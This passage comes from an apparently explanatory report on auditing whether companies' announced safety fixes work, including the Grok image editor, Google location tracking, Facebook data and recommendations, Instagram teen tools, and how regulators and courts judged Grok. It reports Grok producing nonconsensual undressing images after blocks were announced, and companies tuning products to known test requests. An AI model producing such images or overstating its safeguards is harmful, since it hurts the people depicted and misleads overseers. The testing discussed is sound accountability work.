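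New variants of the test requests make it harder for the company to prepare, but they also make results harder to compare over time, since this month's requests may be easier to block than last month's. A test can include a fixed set of requests to measure change and a new set to detect whether the company has tuned the product to the fixed set. If the product blocks more of the fixed set each time but no more of the new requests, the company is probably fixing examples one by one.

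Ordinary-looking accounts make it harder for a company to give testers special treatment. Testers can use them for harmless edits over several weeks, pay for a normal subscription and spread out the sensitive requests. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues also suggest changing network addresses, but this can spoil a test of a geoblock unless every address is in the same country. Preparing accounts takes time and money, and using a false identity may break the company's terms.

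A company is less likely to recognise several independent testers than one, or to know all their requests. But the testers may disagree because they define failure differently, so they should agree on a definition in advance while keeping their requests separate.

Comparing API data with what users see is slow because someone often has to operate the app by hand. A small team can reduce the work by comparing a random sample of requests instead of all of them.

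### When to test again

Brundage and colleagues warn that a result can become out of date within days or weeks because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. They recommend combining periodic in-depth audits with reviews after major changes and continuous automated checks.

For an image editor, a reasonable schedule would be a small check every week, a full test every three months, and an extra test whenever something important changes. Ten sensitive requests a week on one route would be enough to catch a serious breakdown. If the block started failing 30% of the time, the first weekly check would have a 97% chance of detecting it. At a 5% failure rate, the chance would be 40% in the first week and 87% within four weeks. The tester has to rely on the larger quarterly test for rarer failures.

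These events should trigger an extra test:

| Trigger | What may have changed | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| New model | The new model may not refuse what the old one did | Every route that uses it, and the old model where it is still available |
| New app version | A button may have returned, or requests may bypass a filter | The new version and the one before it, on the same day |
| New country | The geoblock may not apply there, or the filter may be weaker in the local language | Local accounts, in the languages people use there |
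| New partner | The partner's product may lack some of the company's safeguards | The partner's app and API, starting with harmless requests |
| Lapsed public attention | The company may have relaxed a block that was annoying paying users | A repeat of the original test on an unannounced date |

A new restriction in one country is also a reason to test the feature in others. When Taiwan made Meta verify its advertisers, Meta found in its own analysis that its systems showed the blocked advertisements more often to people in other countries. Image requests don't move between countries in the same way, but a company that blocks a feature in one country may leave it available in others.

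Lapsed attention is the easiest reason to retest to miss, because no event marks it. When testers publish their first result, they can choose random dates for retests over the following year and set aside the money for them. Grok's image editor is an example of why this is needed, since xAI has changed it at least twice since the last published test of whether it would undress people in photos.

Between these tests, the tester can see what real users are doing by collecting Grok's public image replies at random times and counting how many are sexualized. This needs no new pictures, and it can reveal methods that the tester's own requests missed. The tester should save the results as the posts appear, following the legal limits on suspected abuse material. Posts can take up to two days to appear in TikTok's research API, and posts from new accounts up to four days in Meta's, so the platform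 may delete an abusive post before researchers can find it there.

If all of a tester's direct requests fail but sexualized pictures of real people keep appearing in public samples, users have probably found a method the tester hasn't tried, although some of the pictures may be old or come from another product. If the pictures disappear from public samples but direct requests still work, the block hasn't improved. People may have lost interest, or they may be making the pictures privately.

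Neither method can measure that private use, such as someone using the Grok app to undress a classmate in a photo and sending the picture to a few friends. Only the company's logs could show how often this happens, and the tester would first have to check how many of these edits are missing from the logs.

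## The same check applied to location tracking, data access, recommendations and teenage safety settings

A tester can see when the block on Grok's image editor fails, because the editor returns a picture. Other features can keep working unseen by the user after a company says it has turned them off. For example, a phone service might keep recording its user's location. In four cases involving Google, Facebook and Instagram, the company restricted a feature but left a way around the restriction, and each was revealed by a different kind of evidence.

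### Google's Location History

Location History is a Google account setting that records where a user's phone has been. In 2018, Google told users on its support page that they could turn it off at any time and that "With Location History off, the places you go are no longer stored." An Associated Press investigation, quoted in *Google Tracks Its Users Even If They Opt Out of Tracking* (Schneier, 2018), showed this was untrue.

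AP reporters paused Location History and found that Google's apps still saved timestamped locations. Opening Google Maps stored the phone's location at that moment. Automatic weather updates on Android phones recorded the phone's rough position, and some searches unrelated to location, such as one for chocolate chip cookies, saved precise coordinates. The AP also mapped the movements of a Princeton researcher who had carried an Android phone with Location History off.

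Google could still record a user's location through a second setting, Web & App Activity, which was on by default and had a name that didn't suggest location. Turning off Location History only kept the user's movements off the "timeline", Google's map of their daily travels, according to the AP story in the Press Herald.

Security researchers checked the AP's findings at its request and agreed that Google was still tracking users' locations, according to Fortune (2018). Fortune also reported that a search could reveal a user's location to within a square foot. That figure probably reflects the number of decimal places Google stored, since phones can't usually determine their position that precisely.

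Google replied that Location History was "entirely opt in" and that it made sure people who disabled it knew that other services would still use their location. Refinery29's *What You Need To Know About Turning Off Google's Location Tracking* (2018) gives the full statement. The statement fairly describes how the product worked, but it doesn't justify the support page, which had promised that Google, not just Location History, would stop storing the places people went.

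Google rewrote the page that week to say that other services might still save some location data but, according to WDEF's *Google clarifies its location-tracking policy*, did not change the practice. The new claim was accurate, but people who had turned off Location History were no better protected than before. State attorneys general pursued the matter for years, and a 2022 settlement with a large group of US states required Google to explain its location settings more clearly.

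Journalists' advice to readers also needed testing. Refinery29 told people to pause both settings to stop the tracking altogether, but Fleishman (2018) noted that Google said it might temporarily use information from recent searches even with Web & App Activity paused.

Anyone can repeat this test with two phones and two new accounts. The tester pauses the setting on one phone, leaves it on for the other as a positive control, carries both for a day and compares what appears in the accounts. But the method worked in 2018 because Google let users see much of what it had saved. If a company keeps a location log that it doesn't show to users, both accounts could show no location data.

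### Facebook's cut-off of friends' data

Facebook users who installed a game or quiz could once share their friends' data with its developer as well as their own, including birthdays, photos and work histories. The friends had not installed anything, and few had found the setting that would have prevented this sharing. On 30 April 2014, Facebook announced that the practice would end and that, from then on, "everyone has to choose to share their own data with an app themselves".

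The U.S. Department of Justice later described two large exceptions in its *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2019), which followed an investigation by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection regulator. Existing apps kept their access for another year, which Facebook told developers but not users. When Facebook closed the old version of its API in April 2015, it privately let more than two dozen developers keep using it, including gaming, retail and technology companies and makers of dating apps. Some kept their access for months and others for years, and a few had it through a "beta test" that Facebook left running until June 2018.

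A journalist who registered as a developer in May 2015 and asked the API for friends' data would probably have concluded that the block worked. The exception applied only to chosen developers, so even thousands of requests from an ordinary account would not have revealed it. The journalist would have tested the correct route but had no way to get the type of account that the exception covered.

The evidence came from Facebook's internal documents, which a regulator, unlike a journalist, can demand. The documents also showed that Facebook had decided by August 2013 to remove the access. In an audit the following month, it found one app that had made more than 450 million requests for data, about 33 times its number of monthly users. The documents also revealed, as no outside test could have, that Facebook at one point that year considered ending data access for apps that spent less than $250,000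 on mobile advertising, while asking those that spent more to confirm that they needed the data.

Facebook already had an independent assessor at the time, because a 2012 settlement with the FTC required one to review its privacy programme every two years. According to the complaint, when developers broke its rules, Facebook varied the severity of the punishment depending on their financial value to the company, and didn't tell the assessor it was doing this.

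These are one side's allegations, supported by documents that side selected. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plaintiff's Consent Motion for Entry of Stipulated Order* (2019), the two sides settled, so the allegations were never tested at trial. The FTC (2019) announced a $5 billion penalty and new restrictions on how Facebook handled data.

On the day of the settlement, Facebook said that Microsoft and Sony still had access to data through old code, which supported uses such as running Facebook on older PlayStation consoles. The company called this its own mistake and said it was correcting it, according to the Daily Herald. The disclosure came more than four years after the cut-off, at the end of a federal investigation into this kind of access.

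### Facebook's promise about political groups

In October 2020, shortly before the US presidential election, Facebook told Congress that it had stopped recommending political groups. It repeated the promise after the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. A tester can't check this properly by opening a new account, because Facebook bases its recommendations on each person's interests and history.

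The Markup, a nonprofit news organisation that investigates technology, was already running a project that avoided this problem. The project, Citizen Browser, paid a nationwide panel of Facebook users to let The Markup automatically collect data from their feeds. In January 2021, *Facebook Said It Would Stop Pushing Users to Join Partisan Political Groups* reported on the 100 groups that Facebook had recommended most often to more than 1,900 panellists the previous month. Reporters judged 12 of them to be political, based on each group's name, description, rules and, where they could see them, posts.

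Recommendations of political groups fell sharply after the story and had virtually stopped by 29 January, according to The Markup's *Facebook Says “Technical Issues” Were the Cause of Broken Promise to Congress* (2021). One of the groups, a fan club for Donald Trump's press secretary, went from gaining about 440 members a day to about 300. Trump left office the same week, which may explain some of that slowdown. The panel was also older, whiter and more liberal than the American public, so its results don't represent national averages.

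Because the panel kept running, The Markup could check whether the fix lasted. *After Repeatedly Promising Not to, Facebook Keeps Recommending Political Groups* (2021) covers February to June, when just under a third of 2,315 panellists received at least one recommendation for a political group. This time the reporters searched group names for the names of the two main parties and of politicians, including every serving member of Congress. They then removed false matches by hand, such as a group about the singer Al Green, who shares a name with a congressman. The count was probably too low, because the method would miss any political group whose name included none of those search terms.

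Facebook answered that the groups made up just 0.2% of all those it had recommended to the panel, and that it had recommended more than three-quarters of them to only one person. This sounds like a contradiction of The Markup's finding, but the two figures fit together. Facebook had recommended more than 460,000 groups to the panel. If that number counts each recommendation to each person, the average panellist received about 200. With a 0.2% chance that any one of them was political, the share of people who would see at least one is:

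1 − 0.998²⁰⁰ ≈ 33%

So a filter that let through two groups in 1,000 could still fail for a third of users within four months. Facebook had said it would stop recommending these groups, so even rare recommendations fell short of that. But the filter had clearly improved, since only one of the 100 most recommended groups in this period was political, down from 12.

The panel couldn't show why Facebook was still recommending political groups. The reason became clear in October 2021 from internal work logs that the whistleblower Frances Haugen had given to Congress, which The Markup's *Leaked Facebook Documents Reveal How Company Failed on Election Promise* (2021) describes. Facebook updated its list of political groups continuously, but servers and phones kept old copies of the recommendations, in some cases for 24 to 48 hours, so users could still see recommendations for a group that Facebook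 had just added to the list.

The larger problem was how Facebook defined a political group. Its filter checked only the past seven days of content, so a group with an openly political name could drop off the list after a quiet week and become eligible for recommendation again. About 12% of the list turned over this way. This turnover accounted for almost 90% of the times users saw a political group recommended during the period Facebook examined.

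Facebook's spokespeople had told reporters that the company also considered a group's title and description. The engineers' summary mentions only recent content, although Facebook may have changed the filter afterwards. Either way, checking against Facebook's own list would have missed most of the failures, because the groups weren't on it when Facebook recommended them. The Markup found them because it used its own definition.

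### Instagram's safety tools for teenagers

Meta, which owns Instagram, has announced so many protections for teenagers that listing the claims is itself a substantial task. *Analyzing Social Media Claims regarding Youth Online Safety Features* (Ma, Geissler and colleagues, 2025) collected 352 press releases and safety blog posts that four companies had published between 2019 and 2024. *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (Fairplay, 2025) started from the 53 entries on Meta's own page about Instagram safety tools. Fairplay, an American children's advocacy group, worked with other campaigners, university researchers from Cybersecurity for Democracy, and Arturo Béjar, a former head of safety engineering at Facebook who became a whistleblower.

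The team tested 47 of the 53 safeguards. It left out four that weren't mainly about safety and two that it could have tested only by uploading harmful material. For each of the others, it wrote a scenario in which the safeguard should respond, then acted it out with test accounts. The accounts represented teenagers, their parents, and adults or other teenagers trying to make unwanted contact. The testers kept Instagram's default settings, recorded their screens, and tried the accounts when they were new and again two weeks later.

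One result closely resembles the Grok case. In March 2021, Instagram announced that adults could no longer start private chats with teenagers who didn't follow them. Four years later, Béjar found that an adult account could still do so by commenting on a teenager's Story, a short-lived post, because the comment opened a private conversation. Meta had missed this way of starting a chat. It no longer worked by April 2025, and the second round of tests that summer confirmed the fix. But Instagram had not deleted the conversations that began this way or warned the teenagers in them.

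After that fix, Instagram still suggested adult strangers for teenagers to follow, and an adult could message any teenager who accepted the suggestion. This did not break the literal promise, which covered only adults the teenager didn't follow, but it would probably have surprised a parent who had read the announcement.

The team rated 30 tools red, nine yellow and eight green. Red meant that the tool had gone or that someone could get round it in less than three minutes, even by accident. The team's headline figure was that only 17% of the tools worked as advertised with no limitations. But a yellow tool also had to work as described. It could miss green because users had to switch it on themselves, or because it reduced harm without preventing it. By those rules, Meta's descriptions were true for 17 of the 47 tools, which is still only 36%.

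Some of the red ratings are less certain than others. The testers could not trigger nine tools and concluded that Meta had apparently discontinued them. Another tool, which prompts users to reconsider an offensive caption, did nothing in March but worked in July. Meta may have repaired it or may have been offering it to only some accounts. A safeguard that doesn't appear in a few attempts may be missing, or it may appear only under conditions that the tester hasn't met. The report doesn't include the number of times the team tried each scenario.

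Meta said that the report misrepresented its efforts, according to The Independent. A year earlier, it had dismissed a similar test by The Wall Street Journal as "an artificial experiment" that didn't match how teenagers use Instagram. This objection has some merit for recommendations. Fairplay's summer accounts received harmful suggestions in more parts of the app after two weeks, but the testers had also searched for harmful topics, which may have influenced what Instagram showed them. The objection is much weaker for messages. If Instagram says that an adult can't start a chat with a teenager and a test adult starts one, the restriction has failed, even if the teenager's account is fake. Fairplay acknowledged that its tests couldn't show how often real teenagers came to harm.

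A team with some of the same members repeated the exercise on four platforms between December 2025 and June 2026. The Social Science Research Council's *Broken, Buried, or Missing* tested whether each feature works as described and whether a child can realistically use it. Only 35 of 86 features passed both tests. According to Northeastern University's *Most social media child safety features fail the test, Northeastern research finds*, nine were missing, 34 were broken, and eight worked but were too hard to find or set up.

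The university's figures for each platform add up to 50 failures, one short of the total of 51. The error is probably in its figure for YouTube, 10 failures out of 22. Engadget's *Half of social media child safety features don't work, report claims* reports that every platform failed on at least half its features, which would require at least 11 failures for YouTube.

On Instagram, 20 of 29 features (69%) failed in the 2026 audit. This doesn't show a trend from 2025, because the two audits covered different lists of features and the 2026 audit also failed tools that were hard to reach, some of which might have been rated yellow the year before. Instagram seems slightly worse than in 2025 if only that year's red ratings count as failures (64%), but better if yellow ratings count too (83%). Repeating the same 47 scenarios under the same rules would be more informative.

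Most of the companies' objections to the 2026 audit were general. TikTok said an internal review had confirmed its features were working as intended, and offered to help the researchers understand the app better. YouTube replied that 84% of parents who had used its supervised accounts agreed that the tools gave them confidence. Parents' confidence doesn't show that a filter works, and such confidence makes matters worse if the filter is broken. The audit had support from the Heat Initiative, a campaign group that also supported the 2025 report, according to i24NEWS's *Can you actually keep your kids safe online*. Publishing the screen recordings for each disputed feature would help readers judge for themselves.

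### Whether teenagers can find the settings

A safety tool can work perfectly and still protect hardly anyone if few families use it. This matters more as companies rely on tools that families have to operate. LSE's *More work needed for regulation to drive systemic change* reports that Meta, Google, TikTok and Snapchat have moved away from default protections and towards options such as parental controls.

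*Available but Not Usable* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) describes how 11 teenagers aged 14 to 17 tried to use such settings. The researchers first worked out the shortest way to complete six tasks on TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube, such as making an account private or reporting a post. Each teenager then tried the tasks on two apps they already used, sharing their screen and describing what they were looking for. The researchers gave hints only when someone asked or got stuck, and counted every tap in 88 attempts.

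Setting a daily time limit took an expert four taps on YouTube, five on Instagram and eight on TikTok. Going through all the notification settings took 16 taps on YouTube and 83 on Instagram, where the settings were spread over 22 screens. Most of the teenagers' attempts took more taps, as expected, because the expert figure is the minimum possible and the teenagers had to find the way.

Where they got lost is more useful evidence. One 16-year-old looked for TikTok's time limit under security, family and display settings before asking for help. Another needed guidance on YouTube because the control was called "remind me to take a break", not screen time. A third teenager was surprised to learn that Instagram had a time limit. In daily life, nobody would have told these teenagers that the setting existed, so the study may understate the difficulty. With 11 participants, it can't give reliable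 failure rates for each app, and it doesn't claim to.

A setting that people can reach may still do little. Dong and colleagues count Instagram's time limit as a task that takes five taps, but Fairplay had found that teenagers could set only a reminder, which they could dismiss for the rest of the day. A full check therefore has to cover whether the tool exists, whether it does what the company says and whether its intended users can find it. Laura Edelson, who led the 2026 audit, said the protections that worked best were on by default or removed the risky feature altogether. TikTok's version for under-13s, for example, doesn't let them comment or send messages.

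### What each method can detect

| Method | Case | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device test | Google's Location History | Data that still reaches the tester's own account after a change of setting | Data that the company stores but doesn't show to users |
| Legal discovery (documents a company must hand over) | Facebook's selected developers | Private exceptions, motives and what staff knew | Failures that nobody at the company noticed or wrote down |
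| Donated data | Facebook's political groups | What real users see, and how it changes | Causes, rare failures and people unlike the panel |
| Scenario test | Instagram's teenage tools | Whether a particular safeguard responds, and ways round it | How often real users are affected |

Using the wrong method can make it look as if a company kept a promise it broke. A device test or scenario test would have missed Facebook's private arrangements with developers. A donated-data panel might have missed the gap in Instagram's messaging rules unless a teenager on the panel had received a message through that gap. Collecting teenagers' private messages would also raise serious problems, as would collecting the pictures that people make privately with Grok.

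A panel's size also limits what it can find. If Facebook recommended a particular group to one user in 1,000, a panel of 2,315 typical users would have a 90% chance of including at least one of them. For a group that reached one user in 10,000, the chance would be only 21%. A scenario test can find a rare failure with much less effort if the tester thinks of the right scenario.

The methods also differed in speed. The Markup caught Facebook's broken promise about three months after the company first made it, mainly because the panel was already collecting data. No published test found the gap in Instagram's block on messages from adults for four years, though a tester with two accounts could have looked for it on the day of the announcement. The government's complaint about friends' data also came four years after the cut-off, and an outsider could have done little to speed that up. For a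 new announcement, it makes sense to start with device and scenario tests, which a small team can run within days, and to set up a panel early if the feature varies from person to person. The results can help a regulator decide which internal documents to demand.

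## How regulators and courts have judged whether a fix works

The US government filed its complaint about Facebook's developers four years after the cut-off it described. With Grok, some authorities had to decide within weeks whether to believe the company, and few had their own tests.

Decisions depended heavily on which side had the burden of proof, the duty to produce convincing evidence, because that side loses if the evidence is inconclusive. Evidence about a fix is often inconclusive, since even 60 blocked requests in a row can't rule out a failure rate of nearly 5%.

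### Three governments that accepted a promise

Indonesia became the first country to block Grok, on 10 January 2026. Malaysia followed a day later and the Philippines on 16 January. The Philippines lifted its block after five days, once xAI had committed to removing certain tools that had raised child-safety concerns. Malaysia restored access after 12 days, when X said it had added safety measures, and Indonesia did so after 22 days.

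None of the three governments appears to have published a test of those measures or a list of the routes they covered. The closest evidence is Reuters' second batch of requests, most of which succeeded days after Malaysia and the Philippines lifted their blocks. The reporters were in the United States and Britain, so their results don't show what Grok would have done for someone in Manila. But Philippine officials could have run a similar test in an afternoon, using photographs of consenting colleagues.

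Blocking did get the company to respond. Japan's Cabinet Office, by contrast, summoned X's local subsidiary on 9 January and gave it written questions, but had received no reply a week later. Japan's AI law has no penalties. The three governments that blocked Grok could have asked for test accounts and the date each change reached each route in return for restoring access. If they did, they don't seem to have published the answers.

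### Ofcom could examine X but not the app

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened an investigation a week later under the Online Safety Act, Britain's main law on harmful online content. It soon began sending X legally binding requests for information. Companies can be fined for inaccurate or incomplete answers, so Ofcom has better access to internal evidence than any journalist.

Ofcom's powers did not cover every route to the feature. On 3 February, it explained that the Act mainly covers material that users share with each other or find through a search service. A picture that a chatbot makes for one person without searching the internet is generally outside the Act unless it is pornographic, in which case the provider has to check users' ages. Ofcom therefore said it could not investigate whether the standalone Grok service created illegal images. It could consider whether children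 could get pornography there, but not whether an adult could digitally undress a stranger, which the January tests had found possible on both the app and Grok.com.

Britain's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, partly filled this gap by opening its own investigation into both X and xAI that day. The investigation covered, among other things, whether the companies had built in safeguards against harmful edits of people's photographs.

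Even on X, a single picture in which Grok undresses someone can disprove X's public statement without proving that X broke the law. Ofcom has the burden of proof and needs reasonable grounds to believe that X broke its duties before it can issue a provisional notice. X can respond before the final decision. X's duties include assessing risks, taking proportionate measures against illegal content and removing it swiftly. X might satisfy them even if Grok still occasionally undressed someone in a picture.

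Ofcom reported in the 14 October update to its case page, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), that some accounts had been able to open age-gated pornography on X without X verifying that their holders were adults. The problem occurred only under specific conditions and was not directly related to the reports about Grok. X changed its system immediately after Ofcom raised the issue, and Ofcom wrote that the material was now "consistently restricted" for unverified accounts.

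Ofcom then narrowed the case to illegal content. It stopped assessing X's duties to protect children from harmful material without making any findings on them, and said it might return to them if new information emerged. Dropping part of a large case should speed up the rest, and children benefit from a quick repair whether or not anyone is fined. But Ofcom did not publish the conditions under which the age gate failed, the number of accounts affected or how it checked the repair. Without knowing those conditions, a tester can't repeat the test, and could open a few new accounts, find the gate working and miss a problem that had returned.

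Ofcom said it aimed to publish another update by the end of the year. It appears not to have published one by early December, so nearly 11 months after opening the case, it had still not said whether X's measures against illegal images were good enough.

X also sends Ofcom quarterly reports on what it does when users report suspected hate or terror content. After the first report, Ofcom saw that X was reviewing the material faster but still had concerns about how effectively X removed illegal content, according to Telecompaper's *Ofcom updates on X content monitoring and Grok investigation*. Similar reports about Grok would need to include the number of harmful pictures Grok made as well as the time X took to deal with complaints.

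### Canada asked the companies to show their safeguards worked

PIPEDA, Canada's privacy law for businesses, let the privacy commissioner examine more ways of reaching Grok, because Grok processes personal information whenever it edits a photograph of a real person. *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), published by the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada on 11 June, distinguishes the chatbot inside X, the public reply account, and the standalone app and website.

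The investigation also found that the "Edit image" button on X sent users to Grok.com, the standalone service, where the editing took place. This helps explain why the button stayed free when X put its public replies behind a paywall.

The commissioner relied on the companies' written answers and public sources, and did not report any tests of his own. X said that by 6 March it had removed 126 posts containing abuse material or nonconsensual intimate images after reports from Canadian users. When the commissioner asked xAI for comparable figures for the standalone service, it said it had no reliable way to produce them. Without them, xAI would find it hard to show that its block worked there.

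The companies also supplied dates that can be checked against outside tests. xAI said that on 8 January it stopped the reply account from making sexualized deepfakes of identifiable people. This is consistent with NBC News' report that such replies had largely stopped by the next morning. xAI said that on 14 January it applied the same measures to the chatbot in X and the standalone service. But The Verge got revealing pictures from the app that evening, and most of Reuters' first batch of requests succeeded that week. Either the measures had not reached every account or they did not work well.

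X told the commissioner that its actions had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half. The commissioner objected that nobody could tell what total had been halved, and that people could still make and share such images on X. If the total was the 6,700 an hour that Genevieve Oh measured in early January, more than 3,000 an hour would have remained.

Outsiders had measured a larger fall. In AI Forensics' samples, the share of images showing people in minimal clothing dropped from more than half in late December to about 10% by mid-January. X may have counted something different or used a longer period, but its percentage can't support its claim without a definition and a starting number. xAI provided no figures on whether its measures had worked on the standalone service.

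xAI had not assessed the risks of the reply account separately, arguing that the account was only "an alternative means of access" to services it already offered. The commissioner disagreed because the account published each picture to everyone who could see the thread. The harm to the person in a photograph can therefore differ greatly between two access routes that use the same model.

The commissioner recommended that the companies suspend Grok Imagine on all their products until they could show that their safeguards were sufficient. They refused, saying that their new measures made a suspension unnecessary. One measure barred free users from generating images and video in the standalone service's Imagine tab, but in the Chat tab xAI had only limited how much they could generate. The paywall introduced by March had therefore not ended free access completely, so a route inventory needs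 a separate row for each tab.

The companies accepted the other recommendations. They agreed to have an independent firm audit all three routes every year, with statistics on effectiveness, until the problem is fully resolved. They also promised to provide evidence of regular monitoring within six months, and quarterly reports with supporting data. The audit does not explicitly include the API or other companies' products.

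The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada found that the companies had not yet shown that the safeguards worked, and left the complaint unresolved. It pointed out that they had described what the safeguards "will improve", which is a prediction. The companies could fairly reply that the commissioner never defined "sufficient". If it means that no deepfake ever gets through, no finite number of tests could show that the safeguards are sufficient.

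The commissioner also could not compel the companies to comply (JURIST, *Canada privacy watchdog says Grok generates explicit deepfakes without users’ valid consent*, 2026). He could put the burden of proof on them, but when they failed to meet it, they could still keep the feature running.

### One video in Amsterdam

A Dutch court had already attached a financial penalty to the same burden. On 4 February, Offlimits, a foundation that combats online sexual abuse, wrote to xAI and X demanding that they stop Grok from undressing people. It initially got no reply. After it began court proceedings, the companies' lawyers wrote on 6 March that they "categorically reject any suggestion" that Grok permitted intimate images of real people without consent.

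After the two sides met on 9 March, Offlimits gave Grok a photograph of a real man that same day and obtained a video that undressed him. Grok did not check whether he had agreed. Cyprus Mail's *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI generated undressing images* (2026) describes a courtroom demonstration, but according to the Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026), Offlimits submitted screenshots. The hearing took place on 12 March, and the judge ruled for Offlimits two weeks later.

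The companies said they shared Offlimits' aims, so the dispute was mainly about whether their measures worked. The judge found that the companies had not sufficiently shown that the measures worked, while Offlimits had shown at least reasonable grounds for doubt. That doubt counted against the companies because they had claimed certainty and had most of the evidence. The case was also heard in a fast procedure for urgent matters, in which a judge decides provisionally on limited evidence.

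The companies weakened their own case by arguing both that users could not generate child sexual abuse material with Grok and that no one could technically guarantee 100% compliance. The judge treated these statements as inconsistent, and the second is much more believable. The judge also asked why the measures apparently covered Grok in X and Grok.com but not the standalone app. xAI told the Canadian commissioner that the same kind of measures had covered the whole standalone service since 14 January. Comparing a company's statements to different authorities is an easy way to find a route worth testing.

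The companies said they had repeated Offlimits' requests and that Grok in X had refused them. The judge considered this insufficient. A refusal on a later attempt doesn't show that a block is reliable, and the companies could have tuned the block to those requests. They also reported results only for Grok in X, and the judge did not specify which route had produced the video.

The companies had some reason to complain about the process. On 9 March they asked Offlimits for the account, tool, exact requests, dates and results, but it sent examples only the day before the hearing, which left little time to find the cause. However, the companies had taken a month to answer Offlimits's first letter, and had then denied the problem outright.

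The evidence about children was less clear. Offlimits submitted a sexualized image of an invented girl who, it said, looked about 14, a method other testers should not copy. The judge left open whether the image was illegal but still found reason to doubt the safeguards. The companies said they had not tested requests that specified an age under 18 because this was prohibited. The legal problem was real, but the judge noted that the lack of testing didn't fit with their claim that generating such material was impossible.

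xAI also argued that it should not be penalised for the actions of malicious users. The judge answered that xAI controlled what Grok could do and was therefore the right party to prevent the images. In Cyprus Mail, Robbert Hoving, the director of Offlimits, made the point more bluntly: "The burden is on the company".

The judge banned xAI from generating or distributing undressed images of people living in the Netherlands who had not expressly consented, and from producing child sexual abuse material there. xAI also had to explain in writing how it had complied. The penalty for a breach was €100,000 a day, up to €10 million. X's American and Irish companies faced the same penalty if they kept offering Grok on X while xAI was violating the ban. The judge set a separate limit for each of the three companies, so the total could reach €30 million, although news reports generally mention a single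 €10 million limit.

The ban on X links the standalone Grok app to the Grok reply account on the social network, which X's own announcement did not do. If the app undresses a Dutch resident in a picture, X has to remove Grok from its social network, even if the reply account has blocked every such request. The judge reasoned that users could easily move between the two services to edit and share pictures.

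A geoblock on Dutch users would also not satisfy the order, because the order protects Dutch residents from users anywhere. Offlimits (2026) argues that xAI must therefore withdraw the feature worldwide, since Grok does not check where the person in a photograph lives. The order doesn't explicitly require a worldwide withdrawal, but the only obvious alternative is for xAI to identify the people in uploaded photographs and find out where they live, which would create a serious privacy problem.

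The order's main weakness is that the judge did not appoint anyone to retest the feature. xAI describes its own compliance, and somebody else has to discover a breach before the penalty has any effect. Breaches are hard to discover if a user makes the picture in the app and never posts it.

### The European Commission and the new ban

The European Commission opened an investigation of X under the Digital Services Act on 26 January. It covers how X assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's features to X in the EU. Like Ofcom's case, it starts from the social network, although Vergnolle argues that the Act can reach further. The Commission said at the outset that the risks "appear to have materialised". It doesn't seem to have announced a final decision by early December.

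Since 2 December, a new ban in the EU's AI Act has applied to AI systems themselves, so it can cover a standalone app or an API as well as a chatbot on a social network. The Brussels Times' *Court bans Grok from publishing deepfake nudes without consent* (2026) reports that the European Parliament had backed the ban by 569 votes to 45 on the day of the Amsterdam ruling.

The main provisions of the AI Act's new ban, quoted by Jarovsky (2026) in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, prohibit systems that generate realistic material showing an identifiable person's "intimate parts", or showing that person in "sexually explicit activities", without explicit consent. They also prohibit systems that generate child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the rules if the system is intended to generate such material, as with a dedicated nudification app.

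A general image editor can also break these rules if it meets two conditions. First, its design or capabilities make the forbidden material "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, without requiring significant technical modification". Second, it lacks "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures and other safeguards to reliably prevent" that material. The safeguards must account for foreseeable misuse and correct misuse that the provider has observed or others have reported.

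These words affect how a tester should collect evidence. One forbidden picture suggests that the outcome is possible, but to show that it is "reproducible", the tester should repeat the request in new conversations and on other accounts. The word "reliably" makes the failure rate relevant. A rewording that thousands of users have copied is presumably foreseeable misuse, whereas retraining a downloaded model probably counts as a significant technical modification. Testers should also send their results to the provider and keep proof of the date. The provider then has a report of misuse to correct, and the case against it is stronger if the same method still works a month later.

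The ban on images of adults is narrower than X's promise of 14 January. X promised to stop Grok from putting real people into bikinis, but a bikini covers the parts of the body that most people would call intimate. Jarovsky also quotes an exception for edits that do not increase the exposure of intimate parts. Many of the sexualized pictures that reporters obtained in January, such as those from Reuters' tests, might therefore not prove a breach of the ban, even if they show that X broke its promise.

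The wording is arguably vague. The provisions set no number for "reproducible" or "reliably", so a provider whose block fails once in 1,000 requests can't tell from them whether it complies. A fixed number would be clearer, but it would also give companies a target to tune to. The Commission has published draft guidelines on how the bans apply and is accepting comments until 8 January 2027, so its interpretation may still change. Testers would benefit most from guidance on how many successful attempts, on which kinds of account, make an outcome reproducible.

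National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce the ban, and people can complain to them or go directly to court, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. The provisions Jarovsky quotes don't specify who must prove that safeguards are adequate. An authority will normally have to prove a breach before it can impose a fine, but a provider that can't produce any test results will be in a weak position.

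On the ban's first day, the Commission also used the Digital Services Act to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep nudification apps from spreading through their services. These companies control how most people find the apps, though they may not run the models.

A day later, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). This doesn't prove that their image generators still worked for European users, but it is a reason to test after a legal ban, just as after a company's announcement.

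### American lawsuits over safety statements

On 23 November, the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued X and SpaceX over the sexualized images and what the companies had told the public about safety. No court has yet decided whether the claims are true.

The judge in the Amsterdam case had to decide whether Grok could probably still undress people. A court deciding whether a company's public safety statement was misleading has to establish instead what the company said, which products it meant and what was true at the time.

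The states also have to prove their claims, and a few screenshots may not be enough. But if the cases go far enough, the companies will probably have to hand over internal documents, as Facebook did in the investigation of its developers. Release records could show whether the January measures reached the standalone app, and staff messages could show what the companies knew when they made their statements. The lawsuits are a slow way to find out, since they began more than ten months after X's announcement and could take years.

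Three teenagers from Tennessee had sued xAI earlier, on 16 March, over abuse images that a Grok user had allegedly made from pictures of them. They asked for an immediate order to stop Grok from producing such images. The city of Baltimore sued under consumer-protection law nine days later.

### Accepting an undertaking or requiring proof first

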